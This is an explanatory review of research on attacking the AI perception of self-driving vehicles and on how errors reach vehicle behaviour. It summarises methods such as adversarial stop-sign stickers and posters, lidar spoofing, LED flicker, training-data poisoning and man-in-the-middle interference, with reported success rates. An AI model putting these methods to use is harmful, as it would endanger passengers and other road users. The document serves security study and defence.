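# Attacks on self-driving AI and the defences of whole vehicles: what the surveys found and where the evidence is missing

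## How a self-driving system works and how its AI can be attacked

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle with little or no help from a human. Cameras and other sensors record the surroundings many times a second, AI models interpret the recordings, and a computer converts the result into movements of the steering and brakes. The models are mostly neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They work well on ordinary roads but make some errors that no human would make, and an outsider can cause some of these on purpose. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can keep a model from recognising it. The car may still stop at the junction, because other parts of the vehicle process the model's output before it affects the steering or brakes.

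### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At level 4 the vehicle needs no driver within its *operational design domain*, the conditions it was designed for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. According to *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of research on attacks against driving AI, a level 1 system handles steering or speed but not both, a driver at level 3 may look away until the system requests a takeover, and a level 5 vehicle would handle every driving situation.

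Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a current level 2 system. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states that none of FSD's features makes the car fully autonomous or replaces the driver. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic violations by cars running FSD, and according to its notice, Tesla classes the system as level 2. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions.

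Alphabet's Waymo runs the main American example of level 4, a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. The service reached 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to the regulator's figure reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

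Tesla's Robotaxi service runs unsupervised in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. Customers' own cars still need supervision. Tesla now plans to change that in the second quarter of 2027, but only for cars that owners add to the Robotaxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

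The level of automation determines who can catch an error caused by an attack. An attentive driver in a level 2 car may brake for a stop sign that the system has missed. In a level 4 car, no driver can do this, so the system has to recover by itself.

### A stop sign in a modular system

A modular system divides driving among separate programs connected in a chain. Chen, a co-author of the survey, diagrams this chain for industry-grade vehicles in the lecture slides *On the Semantic AI Security in CPS*. The example of a car approaching a stop sign shows what each program does.

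A self-driving system first senses its surroundings. Cameras photograph the scene, lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar tracks how fast things move, even through rain or fog. For a stop sign, the camera matters most because it captures the word and the colour, while lidar can register a flat plate on a post.

A neural network called the detector then searches each image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. One of the boxes should enclose the sign. Other detectors look for vehicles and pedestrians, lane markings or traffic lights.

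A single image usually has little influence on what the car does. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 14 metres a second and needs about 32 metres to stop under gentle braking (3 metres per second squared). If a stop sign becomes legible at 80 metres, a camera that takes 20 images a second gives the detector roughly 70 images in which to find the sign before braking must begin. The detector will miss the sign in some of these images even when nobody has tampered with it, because of glare, a branch or a passing lorry. The system therefore includes a *tracker*, which links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory for a while after the last detection. Many trackers also filter out one-off false alarms by waiting for several matching detections before they report a new object. Where several sensors cover the same object, a fusion step merges their results.

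At the same time, localisation works out the car's position from satellite signals, motion sensors and, in many systems, a comparison of lidar readings with a stored map. The system can then calculate the distance to the stop line. The map may already contain the sign. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed maps as an additional input alongside the sensors, which leaves the onboard computer free to handle anything new, such as a temporary stop sign.

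Prediction estimates where other road users are heading. For example, a cyclist near the junction may cross, and the car behind may be following too closely. Planning uses all of this to choose a trajectory, in this case to slow down, stop at the line, wait and move off. Control turns the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. As the car slows, the camera takes the next image from a slightly different place, so every action changes the system's next input.

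The planner receives a stop sign as a short record of its type, position and confidence score. If that record is missing and the map does not supply the sign, even a well-built planner will not stop the car for it.

### End-to-end models and the systems now in service

An *end-to-end driving model* replaces the chain with one learned model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and speed commands. Engineers train the whole model at once, adjusting all its weights to improve the final driving output. The model does not have to draw a box labelled "stop sign" before it stops the car. Whatever makes the car stop is spread through the network's internal numbers, so engineers find it harder to trace a wrong decision to its cause.

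That difficulty once kept such models off the road. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that end-to-end designs served only for demonstrations, and that industry mostly used modular designs because engineers could debug and interpret them more easily and write safety rules into them directly. End-to-end designs are now used beyond demonstrations.

Tesla has made the most complete switch. In October 2025 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, described FSD as one continuously trained network, in contrast to rivals that separate perception, planning and control. "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs", he wrote in a post reported in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Gradients are the signals that correct a network during training, so a steering error can change how the network processes images. Tesla switched because it found human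 judgement very hard to write down as rules, although modular code was easier to debug, according to Elluswamy's comments in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The same article says another developer, Wayve, trains a single model for the entire driving task. Tesla's investor documents give less detail. Its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) mentions only a better "vision encoder", the part of the network that processes images, and an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

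Waymo has also moved towards end-to-end driving, but only partway. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which correction signals flow through the whole model during training, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces explicit intermediate outputs, including objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which software can check while the car is driving. According to Waymo's post of August 2026, the company replaced its many specialised modules with fewer, larger models because the old collection had become unmaintainable, but it rejects pure end-to-end driving as a black box. A separate validation layer in the car tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail.

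How much such a layer would help against an attack depends on where it gets its data about the scene. A check against traffic law cannot enforce a stop sign that is missing from that data. Waymo lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the main model's outputs, which suggests that the check depends at least partly on the perception it is meant to guard, though the company does not explain how this works.

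These are companies' accounts of their own products, written partly to promote them, and they omit most of what a security researcher would want to know. They are still good evidence that cars on public roads now run systems trained end to end. Tesla describes its system as purely end-to-end, and Waymo's is a hybrid. Most published attacks target a detector or another single module, so their results may not carry over to the newer designs.

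### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. In the standard illustration, which Chen reproduces, an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels too slight for a person to notice, the same classifier labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

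In symbols, let f be the model, x the original input and δ the change. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the largest change the attacker permits. A targeted attack has to meet a stricter condition, f(x + δ) = t, where t is the particular wrong answer that the attacker wants.

On the road, the attacker faces different limits, set by the physical world. An attacker cannot set the individual pixels in a passing car's camera, and a printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light. A sticker on a sign can be in plain view, though, as long as passers-by think nothing of it. Attacks also differ in the error they aim to cause. A *hiding attack* makes the system miss a real object, and an *appearing attack* makes it detect an object that is not there.

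How an attacker finds a suitable change depends on what they know about the model. In a *white-box* setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained weights, and can calculate how each part of the input affects the output. In a *black-box* setting, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe the outputs. In a *grey-box* setting, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its weights.

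Black-box attacks are easier when the model returns confidence scores, because the attacker can tell whether an attempt came closer to success. A model that returns only a final answer gives the attacker much less information, but it can still be attacked. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, describes work by Liu and Hu in which one specially shaped object, placed in the scene, misled seven 3D models that returned only final answers.

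A commercial car is close to a black box for most researchers, who can observe only its dashboard display and how it moves. They often develop an attack on a model they can inspect and then try it on the car. This *transfer attack* succeeds only if the car's system has the same weakness as the model.

### Routes to the model

Attackers can target a driving model by changing the physical scene, interfering with a sensor, or gaining access to software, training data or networks.

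An attacker can change the scene without touching the vehicle. The sensor works correctly but records something the attacker has prepared. ShapeShifter, an attack in Gupta and Passerone's survey, altered the surface of stop signs, and under physical conditions a widely used detector consistently mistook them for other objects.

Interference with a sensor feeds it a false signal without changing the scene. Lidar is a natural target because it relies on returning light, and an attacker can send laser pulses of their own. Chen reports that crude spoofing, tried with various shapes and angles, never made a modern lidar detector report an obstacle. Chen's group then combined the laser with an adversarial attack, choosing false points that the equipment could produce and that the detector would take for a vehicle. This raised the success rate for faking a vehicle close in front from 0% to 75%.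 According to Chen, the car would then make an emergency stop or stop permanently.

The remaining route is through the computer systems around the model. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds altered or mislabelled examples to the training data. The trained model might then behave normally except when a stop sign carries a certain mark, which it has learned to associate with a speed limit. Gupta and Passerone also list man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder alters data on its way between two parts of the system. They instead classify attacks by whether they target the data, the model or the input, which would put stickers and laser pulses together under input. Sorting by route has the advantage of showing who could carry out the attack: a person at the roadside with a printed sheet, a person with special equipment and a steady aim, or someone who has broken into a company's systems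 or works there.

Some attacks change the scene but work only because of how the sensor operates. GhostStripe, also in their survey, changes the lighting with flickering LEDs whose effect people cannot see. A camera that reads out its image line by line records the flicker as stripes across a traffic sign, and the recognition model misreads the sign.

An attacker may have aims other than causing a crash. Shen and colleagues distinguish attacks that create safety hazards from those that cause traffic violations, such as running a stop sign or red light, and those that try to strand the car, for instance with a fake obstacle or a traffic light that appears permanently red. Other attackers may want private information, such as where a passenger has been, or may try to make a module respond late or not at all.

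### What an SoK is

*SoK* in a paper's title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. An SoK classifies existing work by fixed criteria and draws conclusions from the classification, including from any categories that are empty. An ordinary literature review reports findings, often topic by topic, and its author has wide freedom in what to include.

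Shen and colleagues went through the complete paper lists of leading venues in security, computer vision, machine learning, AI and robotics from 2017 to 2021, added a few well-known works from elsewhere, and kept 53 papers. They excluded studies that altered digital images without showing that the attack was possible on a real vehicle, and studies of algorithms that representative driving systems do not use. For each attack, they recorded the component under attack, the goal, the method and the attacker's knowledge. For each defence, they recorded whether it could be used in a vehicle and whether it would still work against an attacker who knew about it. They also recorded how the researchers had tested their work, which showed how rarely anyone had examined the whole vehicle.

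Such conclusions depend on the categories used and on the date of the search, which ended in 2021. At that time, the detector, tracker and planner were separate programs in nearly every commercial system. The categories still fit much of the published research, but they are a poor fit for the single network that Tesla describes.

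## When does fooling a model amount to attacking a vehicle?

Fooling a model amounts to attacking a vehicle only if someone can cause the error on the road and the error makes the vehicle do something it should not. The first condition can fail because an altered photograph may contain changes that no printer could reproduce, and the second because the tracker may still have in memory a stop sign that the detector misses. *Semantic AI security* is the study of attacks that meet both conditions, and of defences against them.

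### Where the definition comes from

In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) objected that most work on adversarial examples ignored the system around the model. They pointed out that not every adversarial example leads to harm in a car that relies on a neural network for perception. They wanted researchers to look for "semantic" changes, which make sense in the application. These alter something in the scene, such as the position of another car or the brightness of the day, whereas an ordinary adversarial change alters pixel values.

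In a 2020 revision under the same title, Seshia, Jha and Dreossi stated the idea formally. Let C be the model, S the whole system that contains it, E the system's environment and Φ a specification, meaning a precise rule for how the system must behave over time. The analyst looks for a change δ to the model's input x such that

δ ∈ Δ, C misclassifies x + δ, and the error makes S and E together violate Φ

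where Δ is the set of changes that make sense in the application. The usual definition of an adversarial example limits only the size of δ and is satisfied once the model's output is wrong. Here the change must belong to Δ, and the wrong output must also lead to a broken rule. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same approach without mentioning misclassification: an input is adversarial if it leads the system to violate its specification. That wording also suits an end-to-end driving model, which may have no label to get wrong.

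Seshia and colleagues tried the definition on a simulated emergency-braking system that had to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values, too many to check, so they analysed the vehicle twice, first as if its image classifier were always right and then as if it were always wrong. The classifier's errors can matter only in situations that are safe in the first analysis and unsafe in the second, so they searched for errors there. One misclassified image they show, labelled "not of concern", has a car too far ahead to be a hazard. Another has a car slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough for the same kind of error to break the 2-metre rule.

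This formula doesn't require an attacker, because a badly placed car can be an accident. Shen and colleagues turned the idea into a security concept in their 2022 SoK. They define semantic AI security as research that deals with two gaps between the model and the vehicle. The *system-to-AI gap* is between what an attacker can do in the world and the change the model has to receive. The *AI-to-system gap* is between the model's error and a harmful action by the vehicle. The field also includes defences that address weaknesses revealed by such attacks. The SoK allows a study to deal with the gaps "explicitly or implicitly", so a study can qualify without testing a vehicle's behaviour.

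### The system-to-AI gap

On the road, an attacker has to produce the calculated change with paint, paper or light. Shen and colleagues equate this difficulty with the *inverse feature-mapping problem*, which *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) analysed for malicious software.

A learning system uses a conversion m to turn a real object z into a list of numbers x = m(z), which the model classifies. An attacker can often find a change δ that makes the model give the wrong answer on x + δ, but the attack needs a real object z′ with m(z′) close to x + δ. The conversion usually cannot be reversed, because several objects may produce the same numbers and some numbers correspond to no object. Making z′ may also change numbers the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

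They treat images as easier to attack than software. An attacker who controls the pixels can calculate how each one affects the network's output and change the pixels directly. A roadside attacker lacks that control and so loses much of this advantage.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on any real attack, and each has a counterpart at a stop sign:

- *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. A person with stickers can cover part of the sign but cannot repaint the sky behind it.
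- *Preserved semantics* means that the object keeps its original meaning or function. The sign must still tell human drivers to stop.
- *Plausibility* means that the object looks ordinary to a person who inspects it, for example like a sign with graffiti on it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that the change survives any filtering, compression or resizing before the model receives the image.

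### The AI-to-system gap and the system model

Shen and colleagues give two ways in which a successful attack on a model can leave the vehicle unaffected. The missed object may be too far away to require emergency braking, or the tracker may keep following the object despite the missing detections. An attack's success rate against a detector therefore does not show whether the car is in danger unless the rest of the system is also specified.

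Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, call this specification a *system model* and divide it into three parts. The first is the driving software around the targeted model, including tracking, planning and control, where each action affects the next image. The second is the vehicle itself (the "plant" in engineering terms), described by how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit. The third is the driving scenario, which includes the road, the speed limit, the traffic rules and the attacker's goal.

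For a stop sign, Wang and colleagues reduce much of this question to three distances. The car first sees the sign at one distance, must start braking by a second, and loses sight of the stop line at a third, which depends on the bonnet's length and the camera's position. An attacker who wants the car to cross the line has to hide the sign in the stretch before the braking point, because hiding it later achieves nothing if the car is already braking.

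A short calculation shows why all three parts are necessary. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 50 km/h, a car braking as gently as in the earlier example needs 32 metres, and one braking twice as hard needs 16. Suppose a sticker hides the sign until the car is 25 metres from the line, and the car has no map or earlier detection to rely on. The gently braking car crosses the line at about 24 km/h, while the other stops in time. At 30 km/h, both stop in time. The sticker and the detector's error are the same in every case, and only the vehicle and the scenario differ.

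### Hard cases

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* that an attack that edits individual pixels assumes the attacker controls the camera or its data. Without that access, the attack fails at the system-to-AI gap. It would be feasible for an intruder who had already compromised the software between the camera and the detector. Seshia and colleagues consider arbitrary changes worth studying for security, but give priority to changes that could arise in the application.

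If a detector misses an obstacle that is still too far away to matter, the error does not cross the AI-to-system gap at that moment. But if the detector keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, the car eventually reaches the distance at which it must brake. That distance is longer at higher speeds or on a wet road.

A false obstacle can strand a car without causing a crash. Under the 2-metre rule of the braking example, this is not a failure, because a car that never moves keeps its distance. Shen and colleagues nevertheless count stranding a car among attackers' goals, because it delays the passengers and may block the road. Their judgement seems right, particularly for a taxi with nobody on board to drive it away. The specification Φ must then require the car to make progress as well as avoid collisions, since whether an error counts as harmful always depends on what the analyst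 has written into Φ.

When an attentive driver corrects a driver-assistance error, whether the vehicle was successfully attacked depends on whether the driver is part of the system. If so, a driver who brakes in time has prevented the violation. Shen and colleagues define system-level evaluation by the vehicle's behaviour under its driving software, and the three-part system model of Wang and colleagues does not include a human supervisor. By these definitions, an attack that would have caused a violation has crossed the AI-to-system gap even if the driver steps in. That is a reasonable way to judge the software, but it overstates the danger to people when the driver has several seconds to react. Researchers who test a level 2 car should report both what the car would have done and how long the driver had to react.

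### Neighbouring fields

Several older fields deal with similar failures. They differ mainly in what causes the hazard.

| Field | Cause of the hazard | Example at a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic AI security | An attacker causes a model error that changes what the vehicle does | A sticker hides the sign until the car can no longer stop |
| Generic adversarial robustness | A worst-case change to a model's input, feasible on the road or not | Edited pixels make a classifier mislabel a photo of the sign |
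| Sensor security | An attacker feeds a sensor a false signal | A laser dazzles the camera |
| Conventional vehicle cybersecurity | An intruder gains access to the car's computers or networks | The intruder blocks the braking command |
| Functional safety | A component develops a fault | The camera's cable breaks |
| Safety of the intended functionality | The system works as designed, but the design has limits | Low sun keeps the detector from finding the sign |

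Work on generic robustness does not look beyond the model's output. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), for instance, defines an adversarial example only by the network's false prediction. Protection against adversarial examples can be worth having, but it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs. An attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes far less expertise.

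Sensor security and conventional cybersecurity overlap with semantic AI security because attackers can use false signals or compromised software to reach a model. But attacks on sensors and software don't always fool a model. An intruder can bypass the models by sending a false command straight to the brakes, and crude laser spoofing may deceive a lidar sensor without fooling the detector.

The last two rows of the table involve no attacker. *Functional safety*, covered by the standard ISO 26262, concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic parts. *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covered by ISO 21448, concerns hazards that remain when every part works as intended. *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) traces these remaining hazards to "functional insufficiencies" in the design or its implementation.

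A detector's weakness can fall under both SOTIF and semantic AI security. The detector may miss a sign because of glare one day and a sticker the next, and the same remedy, such as a stored map, might help with both. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* notes that signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack the signs they should have, so designers must prepare for missed signs anyway. An engineer can estimate how often low sun will defeat the detector and may accept a very small risk. But a low failure rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence of security, because an attacker can put the sticker at the busiest junction, where it may affect every passing car with the same software.

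### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

The two gaps help to explain an early argument in which the sides were partly answering different questions. Researchers had already shown that a printed adversarial image could still fool a model when photographed. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial stop signs were little threat to a moving car. They suspected that the effect would fade as the car's distance from the sign changed.

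The researchers altered photographs of stop signs with three known methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used detector, found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. The comparison is weak, though, because the detector missed most of even the unaltered signs at that distance. One set of patterns, made to fool a separate sign classifier, was an exception and worked better from further away. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 7% of those signs, against 30% of the unaltered ones. The researchers attributed this to the coarser patterns, which remained visible at a distance.

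Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames a second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run, it labelled a sign a sports ball in only two frames. They concluded that a car's control system could recognise the sign by taking a rolling majority vote over the frames, but they did not build or test such a system.

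Another group, led by Evtimov, produced stop signs that fooled a classifier in pictures taken from a moving car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Evtimov's images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier had received pictures cropped closely around the sign, whereas a detector has to find the sign in a whole scene and rarely places its box exactly around it. Lu's group claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical sign that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

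By December the sceptics had themselves made a sign that could fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) printed three patterns. Faster R-CNN failed to detect the most extreme one during a drive past it, but the other two fooled it only occasionally. The group acknowledged that low contrast between the successful sign and the tree behind it might have helped.

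Two papers in 2018 gave a stronger answer. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) criticised the December sign as hard even for a person to see. They changed only the red part of their own signs and left the white lettering readable. They designed the patterns using many simulated sizes, angles and backgrounds so that they would work on the road. In indoor tests at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, Faster R-CNN labelled one version of the stop sign a person 87% of the time. Their signs also fooled the detector in videos filmed from a moving car.

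Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked YOLO with full-size posters and with stickers. The table shows the share of video frames in which YOLO failed to recognise the stop sign.

| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85% | 63.5% |
| Poster made for YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

These results refuted the claim that a physical pattern could not fool a detector from varied distances and angles. Both sides' experiments concerned the system-to-AI gap. Lu's group found that existing patterns failed to fool a detector once printed, and the 2018 teams made printed patterns that worked. Lu's broader conclusion, that the car would still behave correctly, concerned the AI-to-system gap. It remained untested because none of the groups had connected a detector to a planner or to brakes.

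The test distances are another reason for doubt. Eykholt and colleagues reported success up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) and left moving and autonomous vehicles to future work. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues, a car at 30 mph needs around 15 metres to brake, so it would have to react to the sign before it came within the tested range. Shen and colleagues present the 2017 paper's view as an early belief that later work overturned. This is fair for the detector, but in Shen and colleagues' own simulations Eykholt's sign never made the car run the stop line, and the ShapeShifter sign did so only at 10 mph.

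## What the surveys counted and what they rank as the main problem

Shen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022 and found that about three-quarters of the work they counted tested only the targeted AI model, as the stop-sign studies of 2017 and 2018 had done. They single out this lack of system-level evaluation as especially critical. Later surveys start from other problems, such as the shortage of attacks tested against several sensors at once.

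### From 53 papers to 63 entries

The 2022 SoK covers 53 papers. Forty-eight present new attacks and eight present new defences, with three doing both. Most of the SoK's percentages are based on entries in its tables, not on papers. A paper with attacks on several components has an entry for each component, so an infrared-light attack by Wang, Yao and colleagues appears under object detection, traffic-light detection and localisation. The 48 attack papers therefore have 54 entries, and the eight defence papers have nine because Sun, Cao and colleagues proposed two defences in one paper.

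The table gives the main results. Where Shen and colleagues supply them, it also includes figures for two related fields, from SoKs by Nassi, Bitton and colleagues on commercial drones and by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues on speech recognition and speaker identification. Shen and colleagues give some results only as percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| Result | Self-driving AI | Drones | Speech |
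|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that concern perception | over 86% | – | – |
| Attacks on integrity | 96.3% (52 of 54) | 57.9% (11 of 19) | – |
| Attacks through software or networks | 11.1% (6 of 54) | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| White-box attacks | 66.7% (36 of 54) | – | – |
| Entries with system-level evaluation | 25.4% (16 of 63) | 100% of attacks | 94% of attacks |
| System-level evaluation, camera object detection only | 7.4% (2 of 27) | – | – |
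| Attacks compared with defences | 85.7% and 14.3% (54 and 9 of 63) | 51% and 49% | – |
| Security-venue papers that share code | 20.6% (7 of 34) | – | 50% |

An attack on *integrity* makes a component's output wrong. Nearly all the attacks discussed so far are of this kind, including those that hide stop signs or create phantom obstacles. Cameras are the most common target, followed by lidar. Half of all attacks change how an object looks, for instance with a sticker, a poster or a camouflage pattern. Shen and colleagues think researchers favour this method because it is the most direct way to turn a digital attack into a physical one.

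The share of white-box attacks was already falling when the search ended. Grey-box attacks made up 24.1% and black-box attacks 9.3%, and all but one of these papers dated from the last two years covered. The change is welcome because few real attackers would have a manufacturer's trained weights.

One of the drone figures is wrong. Shen and colleagues report that 88.9% of drone attacks (8 of 19) target *availability*, meaning they try to stop a system from responding on time or at all. But 8 of 19 is 42.1%, and no whole number out of 19 gives 88.9%. Even 42.1% would be far above the share for self-driving AI, where no attack targeted availability.

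### The six gaps

Shen and colleagues draw six gaps from these numbers:

1. Few researchers evaluate the whole system.
2. Defences are scarce. All nine try to detect an attack or reduce its effect, and none tries to prevent one, whereas a third of the drone defences aim at prevention. Lane detection had no effective defence at all.
3. Few attacks go through software or networks. Shen and colleagues cite only four papers for the six entries. Nobody had studied the channel that updates a car's map, or the link through which a remote operator can take control.
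4. No attack on a modular system targets prediction or planning, although an error there affects the car's decisions more directly than an error in perception.
5. Attackers' other aims have had little attention. Two entries concern private information and none concerns availability.
6. Security researchers rarely share their code.

The last gap is a lack of shared code, which limits how far anyone can check the others. More than half of the papers at computer-vision and machine-learning venues came with code, compared with about a fifth at security venues and 1 in 12 for attacks on sensors. Half of the speech papers at the same security venues shared code, so Shen and colleagues do not put the low rate down to unwillingness. A speech attack is usually a sound file, whereas a sensor attack may depend on a custom laser or radio circuit that others would have to build. They suggest publishing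 circuit diagrams and parts lists, along with any software that models what the equipment does to the sensor's data.

They ran into this problem themselves when they tried to reproduce *Seeing isn't Believing*, a stop-sign attack by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues with no public code, for their own simulations. They could not match the published success rates, so they made the simulated detector fail at those rates. This lets them examine what would happen if the rates were right, but it cannot confirm that they are.

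### Why Shen and colleagues single out evaluation

Shen and colleagues call the lack of system-level evaluation "especially critical" among the six gaps, and in their abstract they describe it as the most critical gap at the level of methodology. They do not rank the other five. They argue that without such tests, researchers may make progress that means nothing for a vehicle. They cite an estimate by Jia, Lu and colleagues that an attack on a camera detector can succeed up to 98% of the time and still not affect the tracker.

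This is a different claim from saying that the field most needs defences. If researchers published many new defences but tested each one only on a detector, they would fill much of the gap in defences without narrowing the gap in evaluation. If they instead ran every existing attack against a complete driving system, they would learn which attacks matter but would not yet have made any car safer.

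There is a good case for testing first, because a defence uses computing time in the car, and that time is wasted if the tracker already compensates for the attack. Scores for a single component can also undervalue a defence. A defence that restores only some of the missed detections may score poorly frame by frame, yet may still give the tracker enough detections to follow the sign until the car stops.

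The argument does not hold for attacks that have already worked in a system-level test. Both groups in the SoK that attacked lane detection had shown that their attacks affected the car's driving, one in simulation and one with a real vehicle. Researchers therefore already knew that these attacks mattered, and the lack of a defence was the more pressing problem.

Cost explains much of the shortage. Shen and colleagues estimate that a self-driving research vehicle costs about $250,000, and a group would also need a test site and a way to keep people safe during attacks. Simulation is cheaper, but researchers have to modify the simulator before it can show an altered sign or a false laser return. Shen and colleagues began building a simulation platform called PASS so that research groups could share this work. The SoK lists three papers that used a real vehicle and eight that used simulation.

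They therefore had an interest in the answer. Chen, the senior author, also co-wrote four of those 11 papers, and PASS addresses the gap that the group singles out. Readers can still check the count against the SoK's tables, but another group might have given the same numbers a different emphasis.

Whole-system testing is normal in research on attacks against drones and speech systems, but it is much harder to do with a car. A researcher can test most speech attacks by playing a sound to a device. Many drone attacks go through the radio link to the pilot, so a successful one affects the whole aircraft.

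### Tracing errors through the vehicle

In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the AI-to-system gap by working out what would have to happen inside the vehicle for each kind of attack to do harm, rather than counting who had tested a whole vehicle. They reviewed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on cars, ground robots and drones. They left out end-to-end driving because they considered the architecture unusual, although Tesla was already using it in customers' cars.

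Their method is a diagram they call a *System Error Propagation Graph*. In symbols, it is a graph

G = (V, T)

where V is a set of nodes and T is a set of transitions between them. A node is an attack, an error in some part of the system, or a physical consequence such as a collision. A transition leads from one or more nodes to one or more others, and carries a condition that must hold before the error can pass. One transition can therefore represent sensor fusion, where an error in the lidar data reaches the planner only if it outweighs what the camera reports.

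The nodes also have attributes for how exactly the attacker controls the error (*precision*), how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame (*continuity*), how large it is, and how close to the vehicle it appears. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity.

A false car created with laser pulses shows how the graph works. One path to making the victim brake hard is to make the false car appear close in front of it. This usually fails because modern lidar records nearby objects in great detail, so faking one within 5 metres is difficult. Zhang and colleagues found another path that looks more feasible. If a moving false car persists at medium range, the tracker accepts it and the prediction module may extend its movement into the victim's route. The planner then brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

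The tracker's memory keeps an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it. Of the two main kinds of attack, this makes hiding attacks harder, because the car keeps tracking the real object, and appearing attacks easier, because it also keeps tracking the false one. A longer memory would protect better against attacks that hide signs but might also make the car track false objects for longer.

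Two experts separately drew each graph by hand, then settled their differences. The graphs are organised judgements about what could happen and include no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues present them as a complement to realistic experiments.

### Eight findings and twelve overlooked attacks

Six of the eight findings concern obstacles that attackers face in causing a physical effect. The first listed is sensor fusion, because an object that disappears from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Yet researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that uses fusion. Attacks also need precision, which is hard to achieve because weather, lighting and poor aim change what the sensor records, and the attacker rarely knows exactly which equipment the car carries. Many attacks must also last, and in earlier work on predicting other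 cars' movements, Zhang's group found it much harder to sustain an error for six frames than to cause it in one.

Distance also matters because a false or missing object usually has to be close before the car reacts sharply. Other errors cause harm only in some situations. For example, a delay in detection may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous when another vehicle is approaching fast.

The remaining obstacle is that researchers often join a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a self-driving system. Tests of such a combination can mislead if they leave out the extra rules that real systems contain. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a neural network to predict another vehicle's path only if the vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. It may not predict any movement for a vehicle that is standing still.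 Zhang and colleagues doubt that one published attack, which relied on making a parked car seem about to move, would work on Apollo.

The other two findings are about how errors grow. Tracking and prediction can turn a small detection error into a large one. Errors in the car's estimate of its own position can spread to detection, prediction and planning, because all three depend on it.

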